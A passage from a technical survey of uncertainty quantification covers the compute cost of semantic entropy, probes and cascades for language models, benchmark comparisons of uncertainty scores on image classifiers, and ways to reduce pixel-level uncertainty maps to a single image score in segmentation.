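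Semantic entropy also requires calls to the entailment model. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and checking both directions takes up to 90 calls. Grouping the answers one at a time can reduce this, because the program compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group. If all ten mean the same, this takes nine comparisons, or 18 calls. For the earlier example, with seven answers of "Canberra" and three of "Sydney", it takes at most 22 calls if a "Canberra" comes first and 30 if a "Sydney" does. If all ten differ, it still takes 90 calls unless the program skips the second direction whenever the first fails.

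A program can also skip answers that repeat an earlier one word for word. The Canberra example has only four distinct wordings, so six to ten calls would be enough. Skipping duplicates also reduces the number of calls for Deg and EigV, but grouping does not, because their formulas use the similarity of every pair.

Entailment models are usually much smaller than the language models they check. Suppose the entailment model has 0.4 billion parameters, the language model has 8 billion, and computation per token is proportional to size. A call that compares two 50-token answers, each attached to its own copy of a 20-token question, processes about 140 tokens. Ninety calls then take as much computation as processing 630 tokens with the language model, which is substantial next to 1,500 tokens but minor next to 10,500. If each answer were attached to the full 1,000-token prompt instead, the 90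 calls would take as much computation as 9,450 language model tokens, so it is more efficient to include only the question.

This may explain why papers disagree about which step is slow. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) timed three methods on trivia questions with Llama-3-8B and found that sampling took most of the time in each. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) leaves sampling out of its main comparison and calls the remaining computation for semantic entropy prohibitive. That paper used 50 answers per question, which form 2,450 directed pairs, 27 times as many as ten answers would. Its own score uses the log-determinant of a matrix instead of an entailment model and adds almost no time.

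*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that semantic entropy and kernel language entropy scaled poorly as the number of answers rose from 10 to 57, which increases the number of directed pairs to compare from 90 to 3,192. With about ten short answers, sampling probably takes more compute than the comparisons, but with fifty or more, the comparisons can take as much.

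### Published figures

Many papers rate the compute a method needs only as low, medium or high, and their ratings disagree. Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, rate P(True) as medium and semantic entropy as high, while Ou and colleagues rate P(True) as low and semantic entropy as medium. Ou and colleagues define low as a single model call or simple statistics on existing outputs, medium as several calls, and high as training or maintaining several models. Semantic entropy probes therefore count as high, although they are among the scores that need the least compute at run time. The word-overlap version of Deg counts as low even though it needs several sampled answers, presumably because the rating takes those answers as given.

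The table below combines typical settings with published measurements. The classifier times are from Xia and Bouganis and are for ResNet-50 processing one image at a time on a CPU. The probe time is from *SpanUQ*. Words in quotation marks are ratings by Ou and colleagues, followed by Cao and colleagues' rating where it differs.

| Method and setting | Extra training | Models in memory | Work per input | Extra labelled data | Time or rating |
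|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax scores | None | 1 | 1 pass | None | 40 ms |
| Temperature scaling | One parameter | 1 | 1 pass | Validation set | – |
| Evidential network | Replaces normal training | 1 | 1 pass | None | – |
| DDU | Modified training, then one pass through the training set | 1, plus class covariances | 1 pass and the densities | Validation set | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 30 samples | None if the network has dropout | 1 | 30 passes | None | "High" |
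| SWAG, 30 weight samples | Weights saved during training | 1, plus the fitted Gaussian | 30 passes | None | "High" |
| Deep ensemble, 5 networks | 4 more networks | 5 | 5 passes | None | 84 ms for 2 networks |
| Cascade of 2 networks | 1 more network | 2 | 1.2 passes on average | Validation set | 51 ms |
| Perplexity or mean token entropy | None | 1 | 1 answer | None | "Low" |
| P(True) | None | 1 | 1 answer and 1 short call | None | "Low", "medium" |
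| Semantic entropy, Deg or EigV, 10 answers | None | 1, plus an entailment model | 10 answers, up to 90 entailment calls | None | "Medium", "high" |
| Probe | A small classifier | 1 | 1 answer | Correctness labels, or sampled answers | Under 50 ms added |

These figures are running times, not energy use, and a method that performs more operations can still take less time. Xia and Bouganis also measured a Packed Ensemble, which fits several small networks inside one larger network so that they run in parallel. It used more MACs than two separate networks (9.29 billion against 8.18 billion) but took less time per image on the CPU (68 ms against 84 ms). On a GPU with batches of 256 images, it was slower, processing 335 images per second against 439 for the separate networks.

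### Sharing most of the network

Packed Ensembles are designed to give the benefits of an ensemble with less computation than a full ensemble needs. In this test, the Packed Ensemble's coverage at 5% risk was 53.7%, slightly below the single network's 54.2%. Xia and Bouganis suggest that ResNet-50 has too little spare capacity on ImageNet to hold several good networks.

Shallow ensembles save far more computation because their members differ only in the last layer. For ResNet-50, an additional output head requires about 2 million MACs, or 0.05% of a pass, and increases the number of parameters by about 8%. Methods that sample only the last layer's weights add similarly little computation per sample. Thirty such samples add about 1.5% to the computation of a single pass, whereas running thirty full passes instead of one adds 2,900%. Monte Carlo dropout can also reuse the computation before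 the first active dropout layer, which saves a lot if dropout comes only near the end of the network.

Training several complete copies of a large language model is rarely affordable. Ou and colleagues describe a cheaper ensemble whose members share one model and differ only in their LoRA adapters, small sets of weights added during fine-tuning. This avoids storing several full models, but each adapter changes the model's calculations, so the ensemble still needs a separate pass for each one.

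### Running the second model only near the threshold

A cascade runs the first network on every input and the second only on inputs where it is likely to help. Earlier cascades stopped if the first network was confident and otherwise ran the second. This improves accuracy with little extra computation, but Xia and Bouganis found that coverage at 5% risk improved only after a much larger increase in computation. The most uncertain images go to the second network even though the system will probably reject them.

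Xia and Bouganis instead pass on only the inputs whose accept-or-reject decision is in doubt. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the first network on a validation set and find the threshold that meets the chosen target, such as 80% coverage or 5% risk.
2. Mark a window that extends ten percentiles on either side of the threshold.
3. In use, accept or reject an input immediately if its score is outside the window. Otherwise run the second network, average the two predictions and compute the score again.
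4. Set the final threshold on the scores that this combined system produces.

If the first threshold is at the 80th percentile, the system needs only one pass to accept images below the 70th percentile and reject those above the 90th. About 20% of images need two passes, so the average is 1.2 passes per image.

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Coverage at 5% risk | MACs (billions) | Images per second, GPU | Time per image, CPU |
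|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 54.2% | 4.09 | 826 | 39.7 ms |
| Two-network ensemble | 57.5% | 8.18 | 439 | 84.2 ms |
| Cascade | 57.0% | 4.91 | 687 | 50.6 ms |

The cascade achieves about 85% of the ensemble's gain in coverage for a fifth of its extra computation. Both networks still have to be trained and stored. The average time is misleading for a system with a strict deadline, because an image inside the window takes about as long as with the full ensemble.

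The savings also depend on the incoming data. When Xia and Bouganis used the design to detect out-of-distribution images, which made up half of the inputs, more images sometimes fell inside the window and slowed the cascade. They restored its efficiency by recomputing the window from the scores of the mixed data, which requires no labels. The design also works within a single network that can stop at several depths, so it doesn't require a second network.

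A similar cascade could reduce the computation needed to score text. A system could compute the perplexity of the first answer and sample nine more only if the score is near the threshold. If 20% of questions have scores that close, it would generate an average of 2.8 answers per question instead of ten. However, confidently wrong answers would pass the perplexity check, so the system would not sample more answers to those questions.

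### Training a cheap score to replace an expensive one

Probes shift computation from use to preparation. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) estimates that semantic entropy needs 5–20 sampled answers per question, and describes the delay as unacceptable for many interactive agents. It also criticizes semantic entropy probes for keeping just one number. Its own model is trained to predict the whole distribution of meanings, and a formula then gives the entropy without sampling.

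*SpanUQ* gives an unusually complete account of its preparation costs. Generating the answers took 40 GPU-hours. Splitting them into claims and checking the claims took some 700,000 calls to Claude Opus 4.6, which cost about $1,000. Training the probe took 5.2 hours on one GPU for an 8-billion-parameter model and 9.3 hours for a 14-billion-parameter one. In use, the probe adds less than 3% to the generation time. The training data contains 420,000 answers, as many as sampling ten answers per question would generate for 42,000 questions, so a probe like this makes sense for a busy service but not for a few thousand queries. The Claude calls cost about 0.14 cents each, so checking longer texts could cost considerably more. Some trained scores need much less data. The work on diffusion language models trained its supervised scores on 500 to 1,000 examples per dataset.

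Cao and colleagues' method adds up the probabilities of tokens with similar meanings, such as "TV" and "television", at each position in a single answer. It requires no sampling or probe training. The vocabulary is grouped once in advance, so scoring an answer takes only additions and multiplications, which a CPU can do. On average, the method added 98% less time than claim conditioned probability, a single-answer score that uses an entailment model. The groups ignore context, so words with several meanings can end up in the wrong group. The method also needs access to token probabilities and embeddings.

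Adaptive sampling keeps the original score but stops early when the answers agree. For example, a system might sample three answers and continue to ten only if they differ. If a model gives one meaning 90% of the time and another 10%, the first three answers agree 73% of the time, and the system generates 4.9 answers on average. For a 70/30 split, the average is 7.4. Stopping early makes the score less precise. With the 70/30 split, 37% of questions would stop with an entropy of zero, compared with 3% if the system always sampled ten answers. These false zeros matter most to an operator whose strict threshold accepts only the lowest scores.

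### An ensemble or a larger network

Two networks take about as much computation to run as one network of twice the size, and the larger network might give both better answers and better uncertainty scores. Xia and Bouganis compared ensembles of two networks with larger single networks in two families of image classifiers, EfficientNet and MobileNet-V2. The larger single network gave slightly better selective prediction at lower levels of computation, but the ensemble could do better at higher levels.

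Cascades beat larger single networks at every compute budget tested. A cascade of two EfficientNet-B2 networks reached about the same coverage at 5% risk as a single EfficientNet-B4, with under 30% of the computation. Much of this advantage comes from skipping the second network for most images.

The case for ensembles is stronger on out-of-distribution images. Larger networks did not reliably reject more of these images, and scaling up EfficientNet sometimes did not help at all on a set of plant photographs. Adding a second network of the same size helped consistently. Xia and Bouganis acknowledge that earlier work found more consistent gains from enlarging ResNets, but that work used different out-of-distribution images, many of which were later found to show classes the networks had been trained on.

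The comparison covers only the computation needed to run the networks, and it considers only simple increases in size within the same family. A better architecture might beat both options. If memory is the main constraint, a single network is the safer choice, since even a cascade requires storing two networks.

For language models, the equivalent question is whether to sample several answers from a small model or one from a larger model. If computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, ten answers from the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example take as much computation as one answer from an 11-billion-parameter model when the server processes the prompt once, and as much as one from an 80-billion-parameter model when it processes the prompt for each answer. Sampling looks like a good use of computation in the first case. In the second, it is worthwhile only if the larger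 model's answers are barely better or the operator particularly needs to know which answers to reject.

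## Comparisons on image classifiers

Training five networks or making thirty dropout passes makes sense only if the scores are better than those from a single pass. The benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues tests this for image classifiers. It compares nineteen methods on the same architecture, so differences in the results should come from the methods. For ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, they trained a pretrained ResNet-50 for another 50 epochs with each method. They tuned the settings, ran each method with five random seeds and evaluated it on thirteen tasks, which took 1.5 years of GPU time in total.

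The baseline among the nineteen methods is an ordinary classifier with 78.5% accuracy. Another method, DUQ, was unstable on ImageNet and needed too much memory, so the ImageNet results cover eighteen. Twelve methods produce several predictions or a distribution over predictions. For these, Mucsányi and colleagues tried up to fourteen aggregators and generally used the best one for each task, which gives these methods some advantage over those with only one score.

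### Ranking errors and rejecting them

Most methods were within 0.014 AUROC of the baseline at assigning higher uncertainty to their wrong predictions than to their correct ones. Out of every 1,000 pairs of one wrong and one correct prediction, they ordered at most 14 more or 14 fewer pairs correctly than the baseline did. HET-XL, a newer method that predicts a Gaussian distribution over the features, did no better than deep ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout.

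The original evidential method of Sensoy and colleagues did considerably better, as did PostNet, an evidential method that derives the evidence for each class from the density of the features. But both were less accurate classifiers, and their advantage disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues required similar accuracy.

A less accurate classifier can have a higher AUROC because it makes more errors that are easy to detect. Suppose two classifiers give the same uncertainty scores to 100 images. The first classifies the ten most uncertain images correctly, and the second gets them wrong. Both give the same answers on the other 90, with 70 correct and 20 wrong, and in 80% of the pairs of one wrong and one correct answer among these, the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty. The first classifier then has an accuracy of 80% and an AUROC of 0.70, while the second has an accuracy of 70% and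 an AUROC of about 0.87.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | Errors at 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 80% | 0.70 | 20 |
| Second classifier | 70% | 0.87 | 20 |

The second classifier has a much higher AUROC, but a system that rejects the ten most uncertain images makes the same errors with either classifier. If it rejects fewer than ten, it does worse with the second.

For selective prediction, Mucsányi and colleagues therefore used the area under the accuracy-coverage curve (AUAC), which is one minus the AURC and does depend on accuracy. Every method except the Mahalanobis score had an AUAC above 0.91, most were within 0.03 of each other, and only a few beat the baseline. Mucsányi and colleagues call this task saturated, which fairly describes the differences between methods but doesn't mean the problem is solved. At the baseline's accuracy, a perfect ranking would have an AUAC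 of about 0.975, so the gap between the best methods and a perfect ranking is probably larger than the gap between most methods. Some of that gap may be impossible to close, since nobody can predict which ambiguous photographs the classifier will get wrong.

The choice of aggregator mattered more for some methods than for others. For deep ensembles, scores based on disagreement, such as mutual information, were among the worst at ranking errors, but for HET-XL they did as well as the rest. The deep ensemble result fits the theory of Hofman and colleagues, who recommend total uncertainty for selective prediction.

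They also recommended deriving the total uncertainty from the loss used to judge the accepted answers. This worked on two tabular datasets, but with random forests (ensembles of decision trees) rather than neural networks. On CIFAR-10, scores derived from different losses gave similar results. The two most likely classes had 98.9% of the probability on average, and with only two classes these scores always rank inputs identically. Matching the score to the loss should matter more for a classifier that spreads its probability over many classes, but the CIFAR-10 experiment could not show this.

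### The best method depends on the task

No method was best at everything on ImageNet:

| Task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking errors | AUROC, wrong against correct | Evidential methods best, most others near the baseline |
| Selective prediction | AUAC | Few methods above the baseline |
| Calibration | ECE | Laplace and temperature scaling much better than the baseline |
| Detecting corrupted images | AUROC, corrupted against clean | Mahalanobis best, DDU worst at 0.675 |
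| Matching human disagreement | Rank correlation with the entropy of annotators' labels | Almost all between 0.37 and 0.46, Mahalanobis near zero |

The Laplace approximation and temperature scaling were no better than the baseline at ranking errors. Their main benefit is better calibration, which AUROC does not measure, and both use a validation set to achieve it. On corrupted images, the Mahalanobis score also benefited from extra data, because its detector was trained on examples with the same corruptions at the same severity as in the test. The corruptions come from ImageNet-C and include noise and blur at five levels of severity. The test used level two, which lowers accuracy by 27%. At level three, shallow and deep ensembles overtook the Mahalanobis score, and at levels four and five it fell below the baseline.

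These results may be due as much to the extra data as to the formulas. If an operator knows what kind of unusual input to expect and has examples of it, a detector trained on those examples is a good choice. The results at higher severity suggest it may be a poor choice if the operator does not know what to expect.

Mucsányi and colleagues tuned each method's learning rate and similar parameters for AUROC at ranking errors on validation data. A method tuned instead for calibration or for detecting corrupted images might have done better at those tasks, so the comparison is fairest for ranking errors.

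The benchmark includes two measures of selective prediction, the excess AURC and rAULC, that adjust for the classifier's accuracy in different ways. On ImageNet, they ranked the methods quite differently. Across methods, rAULC had a correlation of 0.98 with the AUROC for ranking errors, whereas the excess AURC followed the AUAC more closely.

### Do the two components measure different things?

On ImageNet, the rank correlation between mean entropy and mutual information was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods that can separate the two. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

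De Jong and colleagues argue that some correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates is unavoidable. Mucsányi and colleagues accept this, because ImageNet contains relatively few ambiguous images. To estimate how much of the correlation this explains, they compared the models' epistemic estimates with the disagreement among human annotators, which they treat as the true aleatoric uncertainty. That correlation was at most 0.45, so they attribute the remaining correlation between the models' two estimates to the decomposition.

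But 0.45 probably underestimates the unavoidable correlation. The annotators agree completely on many images, which creates ties, and the amount of disagreement on the others is noisy. Both effects limit how strongly any score can correlate with the human labels. Almost no score in the benchmark correlated with these labels above 0.46, even among those meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty. The true overlap between ambiguity and lack of knowledge could therefore be well above 0.45.

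Using each component for the other's task gives better evidence against the decomposition. Mean entropy, the supposedly aleatoric score, was almost always better than mutual information at detecting corrupted images, and mutual information did notably well at matching human disagreement. With its best aggregator, the shallow ensemble was the best of the twelve methods at detecting corruption, but with mutual information it was only about as good as the baseline.

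Another experiment on CIFAR-10 varied the amount of training data. When the training set grew from 10% to 100% of the dataset, the deep ensemble's average mutual information fell by 77%, as it should, but its mean entropy also fell, by 64%, which agrees with most of Wimmer and colleagues' results.

The training procedure may also have affected the ImageNet results. De Jong and colleagues found that fine-tuned networks behaved differently from networks trained from scratch in their test of separation, and the ImageNet ensemble whose mutual information passed that test was trained from scratch. In the benchmark, all five ensemble members seem to have started from the same pretrained weights, which would remove much of the training randomness that Jain and Bates identify as the source of an ensemble's disagreement. The benchmark may therefore underestimate mutual information from an ordinary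 ensemble on ImageNet. Shared starting weights can't fully explain the high correlations, though, because the CIFAR-10 networks were trained from scratch and most of their correlations were even higher.

Mucsányi and colleagues suggest taking the two scores from different methods instead. The Mahalanobis score and the baseline's own uncertainty score had a rank correlation of only 0.15. The Mahalanobis score detected mild corruption well and was unrelated to human disagreement, while the baseline's score matched human disagreement about as well as most other scores. Using two separate scores does not guarantee that both will be good, since DDU also pairs two scores and its density score was the weakest at detecting corruption.

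### Mutual information and unfamiliar images

Hofman and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about mutual information. They tested how well epistemic scores distinguish a classifier's usual images from images of other datasets, and mutual information came first in all 23 combinations of training data, foreign data and method. These are some of the AUROCs, where "variance" is the epistemic score for squared error and "zero-one" is the one for counted errors:

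| Trained on | Foreign images | Method | Mutual information | Variance | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Ensemble | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Dropout | 0.835 | 0.830 | 0.701 |
| ImageNet | House numbers | Dropout | 0.969 | 0.580 | 0.857 |
| ImageNet | House numbers | Laplace | 0.994 | 0.956 | 0.983 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | Laplace | 0.789 | 0.713 | 0.678 |

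The two studies do not contradict each other, because mutual information could be the best epistemic score in both. Hofman and colleagues compared it only with other epistemic scores. Mucsányi and colleagues also compared it with mean entropy and total uncertainty, and these were the scores that often beat it.

The unfamiliar images also differ. A photograph of a house number belongs to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, which are animals and vehicles. A blurred ImageNet photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but with less detail to distinguish its breed. Corruption can therefore make an image more ambiguous as well as less familiar, and greater ambiguity should raise mean entropy. Mucsányi and colleagues assume that annotators would give the same labels to mildly corrupted images, up to level two. Even if they would, the network may lose details it depended on. Detecting corruption is useful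 in itself, but it is an imperfect test of epistemic uncertainty.

Neither study compared mutual information with mean entropy on the same foreign datasets, which is the experiment that would best separate these explanations. Until someone does, an engineer who expects completely foreign images has some reason to try mutual information, and one who expects blurred or noisy images should also try mean entropy.

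The number of classes may explain why variance did almost as well as mutual information on CIFAR-10 but sometimes much worse on ImageNet. With two classes, the predictions (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75) have a mutual information of 0.19 bits and a variance of 0.125. If one prediction over 100 classes gives 0.015 to half of them and 0.005 to the rest, and a second does the reverse, the mutual information is again 0.19 bits, but the variance is only 0.0025, because squaring makes small differences much smaller. If foreign images lead an ImageNet classifier to spread its probability over many classes, variance will be small even when the predictions disagree.

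The zero-one score ranked last in every CIFAR-10 test, but it performed best in the same study's experiments on active learning, where a model chooses which images people should label next. Hofman and colleagues started with small labelled sets from six image collections, such as handwritten digits and blood cells, and repeatedly added the images with the highest epistemic uncertainty. They argue that a label is most informative when the predictions disagree about the most likely class, which is what the zero-one score measures. The published curves compare only epistemic scores, so they do not show how much any score improves on choosing images at random.

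### Ranking errors on corrupted images

An uncertainty score has to work on degraded images, because operators often need it then. When Mucsányi and colleagues increased the corruption of ImageNet images to level five, accuracy fell below 25%, but the AUROC for ranking errors stayed almost constant for every method except the Mahalanobis score, which ranked errors badly even on clean images.

The AUROC can stay constant under corruption because it compares the scores of wrong predictions with those of correct ones, regardless of how many of each there are. If corruption added the same amount to every uncertainty score, the order within the corrupted set would not change. But a threshold chosen on clean images may still give a different error rate on corrupted ones.

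The AUAC fell along with accuracy, but the difference between them, which is the average gain from abstaining, increased. Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that the scores become relatively better at abstention as corruption gets worse. Part of the increase occurs because there are more errors to remove. Even a perfect ranking would add only 0.19 to the average accuracy when accuracy is 78.5%, but it could add 0.35 when accuracy is 25%.

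Calibration on ImageNet also did not get much worse under corruption, and it improved for the evidential method and the shallow ensemble. However, the main published comparison of calibration uses only level one, the mildest corruption, so it is much weaker evidence of robustness than the AUROC results.

In practice, a system may receive both clean and corrupted images. The Mahalanobis score ranked errors better on such mixtures than on clean images alone, because it separates corrupted images from clean ones and the classifier gets more of the corrupted ones wrong. A score that detects corruption can therefore appear to detect errors well on a mixture, even if it can't separate the classifier's errors from its correct predictions on clean images.

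### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for ranking errors fell along with accuracy as corruption increased, although accuracy fell about as much as on ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's greater variety makes the scores more robust. That is plausible, but the CIFAR-10 networks also had a different architecture (Wide ResNet) and were trained from scratch, so the dataset may not be the only cause.

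The rankings of methods often changed as well. For each task, Mucsányi and colleagues ranked every combination of method and aggregator on both datasets and computed the correlation between the two rankings:

| Task | Rank correlation between datasets |
|---|---|
| Calibration (ECE) | 0.61 |
| Selective prediction (AUAC) | 0.53 |
| Ranking errors (AUROC) | 0.52 |
| Selective prediction (excess AURC) | 0.42 |
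| Detecting corrupted images | 0.37 |
| Classifier accuracy | 0.22 |
| Matching human disagreement | 0.08 |

The correlation was 0.5 or less on nine of the thirteen tasks, and the best method also changed on nine. For example, SWAG matched human disagreement less well than the baseline on ImageNet but was among the best on CIFAR-10. These changes probably have several causes, including slight differences in how the two sets of human labels were collected. Small random differences can also reorder methods on tasks where most are nearly tied, so a low correlation there does not mean that a good method became a bad one. Whatever the cause, a high rank on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence for choosing a method for a larger problem.

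The benchmark keeps the network fixed, so it cannot measure how much the choice of network matters. An earlier study by Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) compared 523 existing ImageNet classifiers. Mucsányi and colleagues see their results as confirming its finding that the best systems already do well at calibration and at predicting errors. An engineer who can choose the network should compare networks as well as scoring methods.

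ResNet-50 is also an old architecture. Hofman and colleagues also tested a newer type of network, a vision transformer trained on photographs of food, and mutual information was again the best epistemic score for detecting foreign images. This is encouraging, but it covers only one model and one task. Since the rankings changed so much between two datasets of ordinary photographs, it would be risky to assume that they carry over to current vision-language models, which also have different outputs and training data.

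A benchmark like this is most useful for choosing which methods to test first. The plain softmax score is a sensible starting point for ranking errors, because most alternatives performed very similarly on ImageNet and many require far more computation. An ensemble may still be worthwhile for its accuracy or for detecting severe corruption. The final choice should depend on a test with the operator's own network, images and intended coverage.

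## From pixel scores to one score for an image

A segmentation network assigns a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. It computes class probabilities at each pixel, so entropy, mutual information and the other classifier scores give one uncertainty value per pixel, or 262,144 values for a 512 by 512 image. A doctor deciding whether to check a scan needs only one value for the whole image. Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Better than Average* that rejecting single pixels helps little, because a specialist then has to review the image anyway.

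### Averaging the map

Four reductions use only the pixel values u_i:

global mean: u = (1/N) × Σ_i u_i, over all N pixels

mean above a threshold: the average of all u_i > T, or 0 if there are none

mean above a quantile: the average of a fixed share of pixels, such as the most uncertain 10%

highest patch average: the largest average in a window of fixed size that slides over the image

Here are three maps of pixel scores, each 512 by 512 pixels. The "spot" has a 20 by 20 region at 0.9 on a background of 0.01, as might happen if the image contains an object unfamiliar to the network. The "haze" is 0.02 everywhere. The "speckle" has 400 pixels at 0.9, like the spot, but they are spread evenly over the image.

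| Reduction | Spot | Haze | Speckle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global mean | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| Mean above 0.5 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Mean of the top 10% | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.024 |
| Mean of the top 25% | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| Highest 20 by 20 patch | 0.90 | 0.020 | 0.012 |

The global mean ranks the haze as the most uncertain, because the spot's 400 pixels are only 0.15% of the image. The highest patch average reverses the order and is the only reduction in the table that distinguishes the spot from the speckle.

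Every method except the global mean has a setting that can change the result. The haze ranks above the spot again if the share of pixels is more than 13.6% or the window is at least 189 pixels wide. With a window of one pixel, a single bad pixel determines the score.

The mean uncertainty of pixels above a threshold can also fall when uncertainty rises. For example, if three pixels have uncertainties of 0.80, 0.62 and 0.62 and the threshold is 0.7, only the first counts, so the score is 0.80. If every pixel's uncertainty rises by 0.1, all three count and the score drops to 0.78.

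Cropping can raise some image scores even though the network is no less sure about the object. Cropping the spot image to 256 by 256 pixels around the spot raises the global mean from 0.011 to 0.015 and the mean of the top 10% from 0.024 to 0.064. The mean above 0.5 and the highest patch average stay the same.

### The bias towards large objects

The usual measure of segmentation quality is the Dice score, which compares the predicted mask A with an expert's mask B:

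Dice(A, B) = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

It is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks that do not overlap. Networks tend to be uncertain along the outlines of objects, and large objects have longer outlines. Suppose a network predicts a square object and has an uncertainty of 0.5 in the outermost ring of its pixels and zero elsewhere. If half the pixels in the ring really belong to the background, the results are:

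| Side of square | Pixels in ring | Global mean | Ring total divided by object area | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 76 | 0.00014 | 0.095 | 0.950 |
| 200 pixels | 796 | 0.0015 | 0.010 | 0.995 |

The global mean is ten times higher for the large square, even though the small square has the worse segmentation. *VALUES* (Kahl, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) found this bias in scans of lung nodules, where the summed uncertainty rose with nodule size. Dividing the sum by the predicted size removed the correlation. The highest patch average avoids the bias in this example, since a 10 by 10 window at a corner of either square gives 0.095.

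Another remedy is to leave out a band of pixels along the outline and average the rest. This discards useful evidence if the mistakes are mostly at the outline, as Guarino and colleagues found for some images of worms and cell nuclei.

### Using the predicted classes and the pattern of uncertainty

Class-weighted averages first compute the mean uncertainty α_c of the pixels that the network assigned to each class c, usually leaving out the background, and then combine them:

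u = Σ_c w_c × α_c

The weights w_c can be equal or proportional to each class's area. If 90,000 road pixels average 0.05 and 1,000 pedestrian pixels average 0.6, equal weights give 0.33 and area weights give 0.06. Equal weights suit a user who cares about small classes. Neither version helps if the network labels an unfamiliar object as background, because the object's pixels are then excluded from the score.

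The foreground-ratio average avoids this problem. If the network labels 5% of the image as foreground, the score is the average uncertainty of the most uncertain 5% of pixels, wherever they are. The share of pixels averaged adapts to the size of the objects in each image.

Guarino and colleagues also propose scores for the pattern of uncertainty. They compute a weight w_i between 0 and 1 from the 3 by 3 neighbourhood of each pixel, and then the share of all uncertainty that lies in places with high weights:

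spatial mass ratio = Σ_i u_i × w_i / Σ_i u_i

The weight can measure clustering (Moran's I), edge density or local variability (entropy). With edge density as the weight, the haze scores 0 because it is flat. The spot scores at most about 0.12, since 88% of its total uncertainty comes from the faint background.

A higher ratio does not always mean a less trustworthy output. For a network trained on video game scenes, real street photographs gave blurrier maps and so a lower edge score. Guarino and colleagues therefore compute several reductions for a set of ordinary images, fit a mixture of Gaussians to the results, and score a new image by how improbable its combination of values is. The ordinary images need no labels, but there must be enough of them to represent normal use.

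### Comparing masks and predicting quality

Pairwise Dice, which Roy and colleagues proposed in 2019, does without the uncertainty map. An ensemble or repeated dropout passes produce M masks for the same image, and the confidence is the average Dice score over all pairs of masks:

confidence = average of Dice(A_i, A_j) over the M(M − 1)/2 pairs

Five masks make ten pairs. If four networks draw the same mask and the fifth finds no object, six pairs score 1 and four score 0, so the confidence is the mean, 0.6. Empty background does not affect the result, so if two networks draw the same 20 by 20 pixel square offset by five pixels along one axis, their Dice score is 0.75 in an image of any size.

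Regressors can learn to predict the Dice score from examples with known masks. In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) trained a random forest on five features: the average confidence in the foreground, the background and the boundary region, the size of the foreground, and the number of separate pieces in the mask. They also tested a neural network that estimates the Dice score from the image and its predicted mask. Like a classifier's correctness head, both models need examples of errors, so the researchers trained them on predictions for scans that the segmentation network had not seen in training.

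### Detecting images from a different source

Kahl and colleagues tested reductions together with five ways of making predictions and several pixel scores. One task was to segment lung nodules in CT scans, with nodules of a different texture or malignant nodules as the unfamiliar images. In the other, a network trained on video-game street scenes had to tell them apart from real photographs. These are the AUROCs for an ensemble of five networks:

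| Unfamiliar images | Pixel score | Highest patch | Mean above threshold | Sum over image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodules with a different texture | Entropy of the mean | 0.55 | 0.66 | – |
| Nodules with a different texture | Mutual information | 0.65 | 0.72 | – |
| Malignant nodules | Entropy of the mean | 0.91 | 0.72 | – |
| Malignant nodules | Mutual information | 0.89 | 0.75 | – |
| Real street photographs | Entropy of the mean | 0.33 | – | 0.72 |
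| Real street photographs | Mutual information | 0.91 | – | 0.90 |

The best way to combine pixel scores differs even between the two nodule tests, which use the same kind of scan and the same network design. It also depends on which pixel score is used. On street scenes, patches and sums did equally well with mutual information, but with entropy, most real photographs had lower patch scores than the game scenes.

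The street-scene result probably comes from label noise. Kahl and colleagues had randomly changed the labels of some classes, such as cars and people, a third of the time. A network trained on such labels should be unsure about these objects even in familiar scenes, so nearly every game image would contain a patch of high entropy. Mutual information leaves out most of this ambiguity. Summed over the image, it also beat mean entropy by 0.90 to 0.67. The classifier studies lacked this kind of comparison on foreign images, but the label noise especially favoured mutual information here.

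Guarino and colleagues compared more reductions in ten scenarios, including cell nuclei, worms, crops, street scenes and the same lung nodules. Most of their maps came from Monte Carlo dropout. Class-weighted averages and the Gaussian mixture formed the top group. The global mean performed close to chance in six of the ten scenarios, and the mean of scores above a threshold ranked last on average.

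However, the global mean did very well on malignant nodules, partly because it is biased towards large objects and malignant nodules are usually larger than benign ones. This bias would probably be a drawback if the unfamiliar objects were small. The global mean was also competitive on the street scenes, which fits the good results for sums in Kahl and colleagues' test.

The evidence for the exact ranking is weaker than the reported significance tests suggest. Guarino and colleagues resampled each test set 500 times and report some p-values far below 0.001. A one-sided Wilcoxon test that treats the ten scenarios as its units cannot give a p-value below about 0.001, so they seem to have counted the resamples as separate evidence. Resampling shows how stable the ranking is on these images, but it gives little evidence that the ranking would hold on a new dataset. Four of the scenarios had only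 25 ordinary test images.

### Detecting poor segmentations

A model can segment an unfamiliar image well or a familiar one badly, so Zenk and colleagues tested directly for failures, on five sets of 3D medical scans and a simplified 2D set of brain tumours. All but the kidney scans included a shift, such as scanners or hospitals absent from training. The researchers measured the AURC with 1 − Dice as the error, and repeated each experiment with five splits of the training data.

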